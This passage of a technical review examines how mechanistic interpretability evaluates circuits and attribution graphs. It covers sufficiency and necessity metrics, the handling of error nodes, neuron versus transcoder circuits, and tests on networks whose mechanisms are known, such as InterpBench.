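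*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition that used both measures, suggests CPR for finding the components that help a model succeed, and CMD for explaining its whole algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. CMD better matches this report's definition of faithfulness, because a circuit that does better than the model still differs from it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components that work against the answer. These components rank highly because their effects are large, so they are included even in small circuits, where they lower sufficiency.

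The ablation method affects these summaries too. On the GPT-2 name task, a gradient-based method had a CMD of 0.03 when it estimated edge importance using resampled values and 0.29 when it used means, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected the difference between resampled values and means because they also used resampled values to evaluate every circuit.

Both measures weight all circuit sizes equally, so going from 1% to 2% of the edges counts as much as going from 50% to 51%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead average over the logarithm of size, which gives small circuits more weight, and cap the score at 1. In one of their examples, their score reversed the ranking that CPR and CMD both gave. CPR and CMD also measure only sufficiency. In the redundant-pair model, a method that always ranked A first would score very well on both, even if it ranked B last.

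### Testing a circuit against chance

A sufficiency score of 0.87 does not by itself show whether a circuit is good. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaces such scores with statistical tests, three of which check for properties of an ideal circuit.

- *Equivalence*: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts, within ten percentage points.
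- *Independence*: once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

Two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. A small transformer's circuit for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for Python documentation passed only minimality. Wang and colleagues' circuit and another GPT-2 circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year, failed all three.

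A circuit fails the equivalence test if it scores very slightly below the model on every prompt, but passes if it scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often either test would miss a real one.

Shi and colleagues therefore added looser tests that compare a circuit with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the edges from Wang and colleagues' circuit and about half from the other with little loss, so both were larger than necessary.

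The necessity results were harder to interpret. Ablating any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But with resampling, though not with zero ablation, ablating either GPT-2 circuit also did more damage than ablating the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly under resampling.

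## Do attribution graphs meet the criteria of circuit discovery?

Researchers seldom run circuit discovery tests on attribution graphs, partly because circuits and graphs describe different things. A circuit of attention heads divides the original model's components into those to keep and those to ablate, and usually covers a whole task. An attribution graph covers one prompt, its features belong to a transcoder, and some of its nodes represent only reconstruction error. Any sufficiency or necessity score for a graph depends on how researchers handle these differences.

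### Choices that set the score

Suppose a model is adding two numbers, and its logit for the right answer is 9 higher than its logit for a wrong one. The features in the circuit contribute 4 of the 9, features outside it that detect a maths problem contribute 2, and the error nodes contribute 3. On other addition prompts, the circuit's features contribute 0 on average, the maths features still contribute 2, and the error nodes contribute 2. If contributions are additive, the circuit's sufficiency can take four values.

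| Value given to ablated nodes | Error nodes stay | Error nodes ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |
| Average over other addition prompts | (9 − 4)/(9 − 4) = 1.00 | (8 − 4)/(9 − 4) = 0.80 |

The 4 subtracted in the bottom row is the logit difference that remains when every node takes its average value.

Keeping the error nodes gives the circuit credit for computation that nobody can interpret, while ablating them counts the transcoder's failures against the circuit. We already know both results for an unpruned graph. With every feature and error node, the local replacement model matches the original by construction. Without the error nodes, it is in effect the replacement model, which matched the original 50% of the time in Anthropic's test. Ameisen and colleagues treat this agreement rate as their most direct measure of sufficiency.

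Researchers also have to choose which model to run. They can test necessity in the original model by subtracting what the circuit's features write and letting the original layers respond. Sufficiency is harder to test there. If they ablate everything outside the circuit, including the errors, the MLP outputs consist only of the circuit's features, so the original MLPs contribute nothing and the test measures a smaller replacement model. Keeping the error nodes and recomputing them during the run brings the original MLPs back. But each error node then contains whatever the MLP does and the transcoder doesn't, which may include a step that the circuit lacks.

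Mean ablation averages over a set of prompts, so using it to study a single prompt requires choosing that set. Most features are inactive on nearly all text, so for them, averaging over ordinary text is almost the same as zero ablation. Averaging over similar prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common, so the choice of similar prompts determines what the circuit has to explain.

### Sparse feature circuits with and without their errors

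Marks and colleagues measured how much error nodes matter in circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They wrote each activation as a sum of features plus an error term, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance, and treated the features and error terms as nodes. Their four tasks tested subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ablated a node by setting it to its average value at that word position.

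When circuits could include error nodes, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while accounting for half took about 1,500 neurons. An error node counts as one node but holds a whole vector, so Marks and colleagues considered this comparison unfair and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score a circuit of any size could reach.

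In the necessity test, ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error node left in place. The features were therefore necessary, but not sufficient without the errors.

Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand a circuit for agreement across a relative clause. It was much smaller than the best-scoring circuits because they set a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a sufficiency of 0.21. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the interpretable part of such a circuit depends on a remainder that nobody has interpreted.

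Attribution graphs built from transcoders have no residual-stream errors, because transcoders only approximate MLP outputs, so the milder result for attention and MLP errors is the closer comparison. But Anthropic's replacement model matches the original model's output 50% of the time, which suggests that MLP errors can matter a great deal when researchers remove all of them at once.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an AI Safety Camp project, ablated the residual-stream errors in Gemma 2 2B at the last word of the prompt, in all but the last two layers. Sufficiency fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 raised it to roughly 0.8. Most of the errors' effect on the answer may therefore pass through a small number of readable features. This could be because the errors hold unfinished stages of those features, which the model builds up over several layers.

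A reader suggested a more mundane explanation, that removing the errors gives later layers unfamiliar inputs, so they can't compute the features. The researchers replied that inserting error values from a prompt with the opposite answer pushes the model towards that answer, so the errors must carry some information about the prompt. The reader agreed that this weakened the objection, though both explanations could be partly true.

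The choice between zero and mean ablation also affected the results, but not in a consistent direction. Setting errors in a few neighbouring layers to zero did more harm than setting them to their averages. But in the restoration experiment, zero ablation gave better scores. With 100 features restored at layers 16 to 19, sufficiency reached 1.0.

### Circuits made of neurons

Circuits made of the model's own neurons avoid the problem because neurons leave no error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), from Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, argues that such circuits can be as small as those made of learned features.

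The researchers used the same four agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. They ranked the nodes by estimated effect on the logit difference between the two verb forms, kept the top $k$, and set the rest to their averages in the original model. They also ablated the circuit and measured the remainder. For comparison, they used sparse autoencoders with eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions. The autoencoder circuits could include error nodes that ranked highly enough.

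Two changes made the neuron circuits much smaller. One was to use the neurons' activations inside the MLP. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which is a sum over many neurons, and Marks and colleagues had defined "neuron" loosely enough to include them. Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

The other change was to use RelP for the ranking instead of the usual method, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between one prompt's activations and another's. RelP needs only one backward pass, which treats the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever an MLP multiplies two values read from the residual stream. If the values are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but multiplying each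 value by its gradient and adding the results gives $2\times3 + 3\times2 = 12$, so halving the gradients brings the total back to 6.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features to score as well. RelP closed the gap between neurons and autoencoder features on MLP outputs, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect sufficiency and a remainder near zero. The methods ranked the same with zero ablation, and with circuits found from single prompts instead of pairs. On Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons came close to autoencoder features, and wider autoencoders made little difference.

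If anything, the autoencoder circuits had an advantage because they could use error nodes. But the tests are narrow, since all four tasks involve choosing between a singular and a plural verb. The neuron circuits also contain only MLP neurons, and under the paper's definition only nodes in the graph's basis can be ablated, so the attention heads stay intact. A sufficiency near 1 therefore means that 200 neurons account for nearly all of the MLP neurons' effect on the task, given whatever the heads contribute.

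The researchers also tested the connections between neurons. They ranked the edges among the top 1,000 neurons and kept about 100,000, or 10% of the candidates, which gave a sufficiency above 0.8. But they removed a neuron only when it had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. Their evaluation appears to ablate these removed neurons, not individual edges. If so, the remaining neurons kept their pruned connections during the test, and the score mostly reflects the choice of neurons.

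### Where neurons match transcoders

None of these scores compares neurons with transcoders. For CLTs, the evidence is that neurons can reproduce some of Anthropic's case studies. The main case study uses 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. On the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 of them by hand. These 23 fell into the same kinds of groups as Anthropic's CLT features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

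Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. The researchers report comparable results for two more of Anthropic's case studies, on addition and antonyms in several languages.

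These results show that neurons and CLT features can lead to similar accounts of a behaviour, although in different models. Quantitative comparisons between neurons and transcoders depend on the metric. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments, neurons did better than transcoders on KL divergence after a small correction. On the replacement score, uncorrected neurons did about as well as TopK transcoders but worse than JumpReLU transcoders.

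Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly beat neurons, but their baseline kept only neurons whose activation passed a threshold. The neuron-circuit researchers object that a fairer baseline would run the same tracing method on all the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues also expected graphs made from raw neurons to yield "plenty of interesting insights".

### Why Anthropic doesn't score its highlighted subgraphs

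Ameisen and colleagues do not score the small diagrams in their case studies because the diagrams omit "boring" features that the answer needs. For example, if researchers ablated the omitted features that recognise a maths problem, the model might not output a number, and the diagram would score badly even if it correctly showed how the model finds the last digit.

A critic can reply that mean ablation already deals with this. If the average comes from other addition prompts, the maths features stay on, and the diagram only has to include the features that distinguish one sum from another. In the example with a logit difference of 9, this change alone raised the score from 0.44 to 0.80. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, which is to compare a family of prompts and set aside the features active on all of them. The score would depend on the choice of family,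 but researchers could report scores for several families. Without any score, readers can't tell whether a feature missing from the diagram is routine or essential to the computation.

A high sufficiency score would not show that the model uses the circuit either. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that pruning a language model by learning which parts to keep can produce circuits that the original model doesn't use. Earlier work had found that similar methods could perform well on image tasks even in networks with random weights. The risk is greatest when the search for a circuit optimises for performance on the task. Attribution graphs avoid the risk from that kind of search because their edges come from a fixed calculation, although training the transcoder carries risks of its own.

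Ameisen and colleagues also consider necessity "a somewhat restrictive notion", because several mechanisms often contribute to an answer in parallel. One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completes with "basketball". In the graph, one path from the words "plays" and "sport" promotes sports in general, and another from the name promotes basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path.

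That example passes a necessity test, since the answer depends on both paths. The objection applies to redundant mechanisms, where either one is enough. Even then, it is more an objection to ablating one mechanism at a time than to necessity itself. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion already allows for redundancy, because a component meets it if removing that component matters once some other parts of the circuit are gone. A critic could therefore accept Anthropic's point about parallel mechanisms and still ask for ablations of several features in combination. This is difficult in practice because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

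### Ablations in the original model

Published experiments that ablate an entire graph-derived circuit in the original model seem rare. Ameisen and colleagues, Hanna and Ameisen, and Mazur and colleagues all change selected features and leave the rest of the model in place. This can show that the features matter, but not that they are enough to produce the behavior.

Mazur and colleagues tried to correct the default colour that an image generator gives an object, using features that their graph linked to the problem, and checked whether this destroyed the object. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's features corrected the colour more often and destroyed the object less often than a baseline of features that tend to be active at the same time. The graph's features still destroyed about a third of the objects, so many of them affected more than colour.

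Passing a necessity test is weak evidence that a graph is complete, because breaking a behaviour usually takes far fewer parts than producing it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the component circuits that four models, from GPT-2 to Qwen 3 4B, use to handle the difference between living and non-living things. The researchers ranked the edges between components by estimated importance and replaced the top ones with their values on a corrupted prompt. Replacing just 20 edges reduced the score to below 0.1 of the full model's performance in every model, even though the circuits that could reproduce the behaviour alone were often large. Marks and colleagues found the same imbalance in circuits made of features.

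### One prompt or a whole task

An average score over a task can misrepresent most of its prompts. The AI Safety Camp researchers found this with a circuit of about 1,000 nodes for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, which had an average sufficiency of 0.83. Some prompts had extreme scores because the model barely preferred the right verb, which made the score's denominator tiny. When the researchers kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident, the average fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

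An attribution graph avoids this averaging, but it may include details that don't carry over to other prompts. Marks and colleagues had to start their sufficiency test at layer 2, because features in the earliest layers respond to particular words, and the test prompts used different words from the prompts that produced the circuit. For example, a graph for a sentence about secretaries will contain "secretaries" features that don't help explain a sentence about athletes.

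Researchers can test sufficiency on single prompts without defining a task. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, did this on about 5,000 Wikipedia passages with ten language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each passage, they searched backwards from the final position, repeatedly adding the edge that contributed the largest share of its target's input. They then set all other edges to zero, ran the model, and measured the total variation distance between its output and the full model's, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in token probabilities. If the full model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the subgraph gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.2.

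About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token. For a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, that is roughly 5,000 edges out of 5 million. With 1% of the edges, the subgraph recovered 40% to 60% of the probability, and further improvement required much larger subgraphs. More edges were also needed when the model was less certain. The score therefore depends on whether a graph has to explain only the model's top choice or its whole distribution, and attribution graphs are mostly built to explain a few likely tokens.

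The edges in Kervadec and colleagues' graphs are the contributions of attention heads and MLPs, not of transcoder features, so the subgraphs are not readable explanations. But their method could be applied to attribution graphs, since it needs only one prompt and no average activations.

Two different single-prompt graphs need not mean that the model uses two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues found that their circuits for copying common and rare tokens looked different but worked on each other's inputs. The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, which could easily be mistaken for specialisation, but circuits also differed when Makou and colleagues repeated the search on tokens of the same frequency. They recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

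The evaluation method also mattered. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Compared with keeping only the selected edges, this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. Similarly, interventions on attribution graphs usually change features, not edges, so they don't rule out that a group of features produces the right answer through connections the graph doesn't show.

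Makou and colleagues say that they did not test for specialisation in the features inside a component, which is the level that attribution graphs describe. At that level, graphs are likely to exaggerate differences in how the model handles prompts. Anthropic's researchers found no single feature that was active on every prompt in their test that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Graphs for two of these prompts might therefore use different "say 'during'" features even if the model handles both in the same way. A simple transfer test can't resolve this, because ablating a feature from one graph does nothing on a prompt where the feature is off. Researchers would first have to group features with the same role and then test whether the groups are interchangeable.

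High overlap between circuits is easier to interpret than low overlap. Marks and colleagues found that their circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase shared many features, which is good evidence that Pythia-70M treats the two constructions alike. These circuits overlapped less with the circuits for simple sentences, but Makou and colleagues' results suggest that lower overlap alone doesn't show that the model uses a different mechanism for simple sentences.

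## Which metrics pick out the right mechanism when it is known?

Nobody knows exactly how GPT-2 or Claude computes an answer, so researchers can't check a high faithfulness score on those models against the true mechanism. They instead test metrics on networks whose mechanism they know. They build or train such a network, fit a substitute to it or search it for a circuit, and check whether the best-scoring results contain the network's real parts. In two tiny examples, Olah's absolute-value layer and the Boolean network of Lange and colleagues, a substitute scored well with the wrong mechanism. Larger test networks also let researchers measure partial recovery of the mechanism.

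### A language model with readable neurons

The five-layer language model in *Sparse Transformer* learned from short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. At each layer and token, its MLP computes the activations of 8,192 neurons, keeps the eight largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{out}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{in}\,x)\big)$$

Each neuron has a key (the direction it reads, a row of $V_{in}$) and a value vector (the direction it writes, a column of $V_{out}$). The layer's output is exactly a sum of eight scaled value vectors. Transcoders and sparse autoencoders both assume outputs have this form, and here the researchers know the right vectors.

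The limit of eight forces neurons to specialise. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from the texts that activated them most, then used the descriptions to judge which other texts would activate them. It was right 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 61% of the time for neurons from a dense model that predicts text equally well, and 67% for neurons from a dense model of the same width.

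The researchers then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the third layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active per token, the same as the real MLP. They scored recovery by mean-max cosine similarity. For each true vector $u_i$, they found the most similar learned vector $r_j$, then averaged over all $N$ true vectors:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

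The transcoder had a normalised squared error of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.709 to the true value vectors, compared with 0.038 and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder did worse even though its task was easier, since its input is the output it has to reconstruct. The researchers' explanation is that an autoencoder can reconstruct well with directions that are merely convenient, while a transcoder must also correctly determine when each direction is used.

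The transcoder may have won because its design copies the MLP's, so the researchers repeated the comparison with other sparsity rules, averaging over three training runs each.

| Sparsity rule | Transcoder: error | Transcoder: similarity | Autoencoder: error | Autoencoder: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.709 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.661 | 0.068 | 0.378 |
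| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.720 | 0.025 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK (budget shared across a batch) | 0.010 | 0.701 | 0.045 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 0.036 | 0.559 | 0.053 | 0.365 |

Reconstruction error ranks the five transcoder versions in the same order as their recovery of the true vectors, and it misorders only one neighbouring pair of autoencoders. It is a poor guide for comparing transcoders with autoencoders. The autoencoder with 16 active features has a lower error than the Matryoshka transcoder but recovers the true vectors less well. Reconstruction error therefore seems usable for choosing among similar transcoders, but much less so for choosing between kinds of substitute.

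Recovery was far from complete even where the scores were good. A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the transcoder's similarity was only 0.564 for the keys, which determine when a neuron activates. It reached these similarities while explaining 99% of the variance. Part of the gap may come from rare neurons, which barely affect the error but count as much as common ones in the average similarity. For comparison, the best of 8,192 random directions in this model's 256-dimensional stream would have a similarity of about 0.24.

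The similarity score can also overstate how many true vectors a substitute has recovered. If two true vectors are 60 degrees apart and one learned vector lies halfway between them, it has a cosine of 0.87 with both, so one feature counts as recovering two neurons. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on synthetic data, uses a score that pairs each learned vector with at most one true vector. It also reports the fraction of learned features that have distinct best matches.

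### Equal error, very different recovery

Synthetic data can more clearly distinguish reconstructing activations from recovering the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated each 100-dimensional activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of features and L0.

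When some directions were far more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, so FVU could not have been used to identify the best one. The TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of which were among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a BatchTopK autoencoder that still explained about two thirds of the variance found three directions out of 3,200. The true directions were therefore recoverable, and the other autoencoders converged to a different solution.

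Korznikov and colleagues also tested the usual metrics on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders whose directions or activation patterns they tied to random starting values. These scored about as well as normal autoencoders on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). This is weaker evidence against the metrics than it seems, because one of the baselines let each direction move until its cosine with its starting value fell to 0.8. A direction can then turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its start. Still, if the metrics barely change when training is this restricted, a good score gives little reason to believe the features are real.

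These experiments used autoencoders, which *Sparse Transformer* found to be weaker than transcoders. Transcoders might recover more, but their reconstruction error isn't enough to show that they would.

### Students that copy a layer's output

Shabalin and Piotrowski used an MLP from a real model as the known network, or teacher. They froze the MLP at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons, and trained new MLPs of the same design, the students, to reproduce its outputs. They counted a teacher neuron as recovered if its reading and writing directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a student neuron.

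| Student's neurons | Most teacher neurons it could copy one for one | Teacher neurons recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 100% | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 50% | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 12.5% | 0.9% |

Over the same range, FVU rose only from 0.023 to 0.152. The narrowest student explained 85% of the variance but copied fewer than one in a hundred of the teacher's neurons, although it had room for one in eight. The full-width student could have matched the teacher exactly, but it missed more than a quarter of the neurons.

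The students were more likely to recover teacher neurons with strong activations. A teacher neuron's mean squared activation predicted, with an AUC of 0.94, whether the narrowest student would recover it. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders have the same bias towards whatever contributes most to the error.

The 2,560-neuron student doesn't copy one teacher neuron that activates on opening brackets in parenthetical asides, and no student neuron has a cosine above 0.26 with it. The student has its own bracket detector, but it pushes the output the wrong way along the teacher neuron's writing direction. Most of the push in the correct direction comes from punctuation neurons, especially one for em dashes that also tends to be active where the teacher's neuron is. The student's output is roughly right because the contributions of several unrelated detectors add up to nearly the same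 vector.

*Sparse Transformer* reports a similar experiment with a readable teacher. The researchers compressed one of the teacher's MLPs, which has 8,192 sparse neurons, into a dense student with 1,024. The student's error was 0.078, but a typical student neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 teacher neurons. One student neuron mixed body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time.

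These students are dense and narrow, while transcoders are sparse and usually much wider than the layer they replace. On layer 22 of the same Gemma model, increasing the transcoder's width from 32,000 to 256,000 features raised the share of MLP neurons matched by at least one feature from 78% to 93%. But the test assumes that neurons are the right units in Gemma, which is far from certain. The assumption is much safer in the sparse model.

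### Sufficient circuits in the readable model

*Sparse Transformer* also searched for the neurons behind 16 predictions. For example, the model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat" at a probability of 0.98. The search added neurons one at a time, zeroing all the others, until the circuit alone gave the predicted word at least 95% of its normal probability.

For this prompt 11 neurons were enough. They included some for the words "for", "something" and "to", one for hunger, and later ones that promote "eat". Removing these 11 left 20% of the word's probability, while removing 11 random neurons left 99.8%. Across the prompts, 15 of the 16 circuits reached 0.95 within the limit of 50 neurons, and the median size was 12.

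As the circuits grew, they became sufficient well before they became necessary. When the researchers removed each circuit at the size where its sufficiency first reached 0.95, nine of the 15 predictions fell to 20% of their normal probability or less. The other six kept between 33% and 91%. The worst case was "She brushed her hair and looked in the", where three neurons were enough to produce "mirror" but removing them barely lowered its probability. Removing 20 neurons still left 63% of the normal probability.

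A sufficient circuit can be incomplete even when the model's neurons are readable, because the model can reach an answer by several routes. The researchers know the true neurons in this model but not the true circuit for each sentence, so these results can't show which circuit is right.

### Transformers with a built-in circuit

To know the circuit as well, researchers build it into the model. The compiler *Tracr* (2023) turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting model implements the program exactly, but it is unusual because most of its weights are zero and no features share a direction.

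For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers that follow known programs but look more natural than compiled networks. They match each part of the compiled network to a part of the new one. During training, they run both networks on one input, replace the activations of a matched pair of parts with their values on a second input, and penalise the new network if the two outputs differ. Unmatched parts could still influence the answer, so they also swap those parts' activations and penalise any change in the output. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one with a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences with the right name.

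They tested how well five circuit discovery methods ranked true edges above false ones in 16 of these networks. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier tests on human-found circuits had not shown this difference. Simple gradient-based ranking did badly, but this is probably an artifact of the training, which had made the networks' gradients very small.

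Mueller and colleagues built a similar network for the name task and reported how well each method recovered its built-in circuit, alongside their CMD score, for which lower is better. Patching every edge separately gave the best CMD of any method on GPT-2, 0.02, but on the built-in circuit its AUC for ranking true edges above false ones was 0.28, worse than random ranking at 0.44. Gradient ranking had a higher AUC with mean values than with resampled values (0.78 versus 0.73), but a much worse CMD on GPT-2. These results suggest that CMD may not pick out the right mechanism, but the CMD and recovery scores come from different networks, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the slow edge-by-edge method. A direct test would compute CMD on the network with the built-in circuit.

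### How often sufficiency prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, scored circuits on ten of the *InterpBench* networks, whose mechanisms are known. For each network, they made altered copies of the true circuit by swapping some of its parts for others, keeping the size the same. They scored each circuit by KL divergence from the full model and checked on new prompts how often its answers agreed with the model's. A score "misranks" a pair of circuits if it rates the one that agrees less often as better. Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs.

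Depending on the network, the score misranked 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs of altered circuits with resample ablation and 8.4% to 70.2% with zero ablation. In one network, zero ablation ranked an altered copy above the true circuit in 72% of comparisons, although those copies agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. Resample ablation did so in 1.1% of comparisons for that network.

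Changing the formula doesn't solve this. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher in 14,864 of 467,958 comparisons on these networks, so a ranking can be wrong even when all three agree. Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replacement values, which give the circuit's own parts inputs they never normally receive. To test this, they restored some of the original model's signals outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs, and the better circuit then ranked higher in 96.

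Resampling did fairly well in this comparison, since its mistakes were mostly small (a median loss of 0.5 points). The comparison favours it, though, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure agreement on the new prompts. A more basic limit is that agreement measures whether a circuit gives the right answers, not whether it has the right parts. In one network the true circuit agreed with the model 97.8% of the time, while equally large circuits from a gradient-based search averaged 100%. Neither score would have picked out the true circuit in that network.

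Comparing hidden states can identify the right mechanism better than comparing outputs. Sun and Toneva trained their 600 permutation checkers with the *InterpBench* technique. To compute their score, they make a variant of one model by altering parts its circuit doesn't use, then check whether the variant's hidden states are closer to that model's or to a second model's. If both models use the same algorithm, each should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer to the model it was made from, the score is 0.

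The score separated the hand-coded algorithms. Its results on the name task in trained models were also consistent with earlier work, which had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. Pairs of models from the same family averaged 0.73 and 0.92, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. But someone has to find the circuit before making the variants, so the score is better suited to comparing two models than to choosing a circuit within one model.

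### From small networks to large ones

Bad results on these networks carry over to real models better than good results do. Gupta and colleagues call *InterpBench* a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one algorithm won't find one in a frontier model. That is mostly right, although the failure of plain gradients shows that a test network can be hard in ways that real models aren't.

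Success is weaker evidence because the networks leave out much of what makes real models difficult. *InterpBench* training stops parts outside the circuit from affecting the answer, so it removes the kind of hidden backup components that misled researchers studying GPT-2. The readable language model has redundancy and real text, but its neurons mostly track grammar, story conventions and characters' states. It also has an exact sparse solution, which an ordinary MLP may not have. The Gemma students avoid that objection, but using them means assuming that neurons are the units to recover.

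No published study appears to have checked replacement or completeness scores against a known mechanism. Zhuo and colleagues computed them on Qwen3-8B-Base, whose mechanisms are unknown. The closest evidence comes from the Boolean network, where the cross-layer transcoder would score 1 on both metrics even though it skips a step.

The readable language model would be a good place to run the missing test. Researchers could train transcoders for all five layers, at several sizes and sparsities, and compare each transcoder graph node by node with a graph made from the model's own neurons. If the transcoders with higher replacement scores also had features and edges closer to the real ones, that would be some evidence that the score measures mechanism. Adding cross-layer transcoders would show whether their higher scores come from better features or from shorter paths that the model doesn't take.
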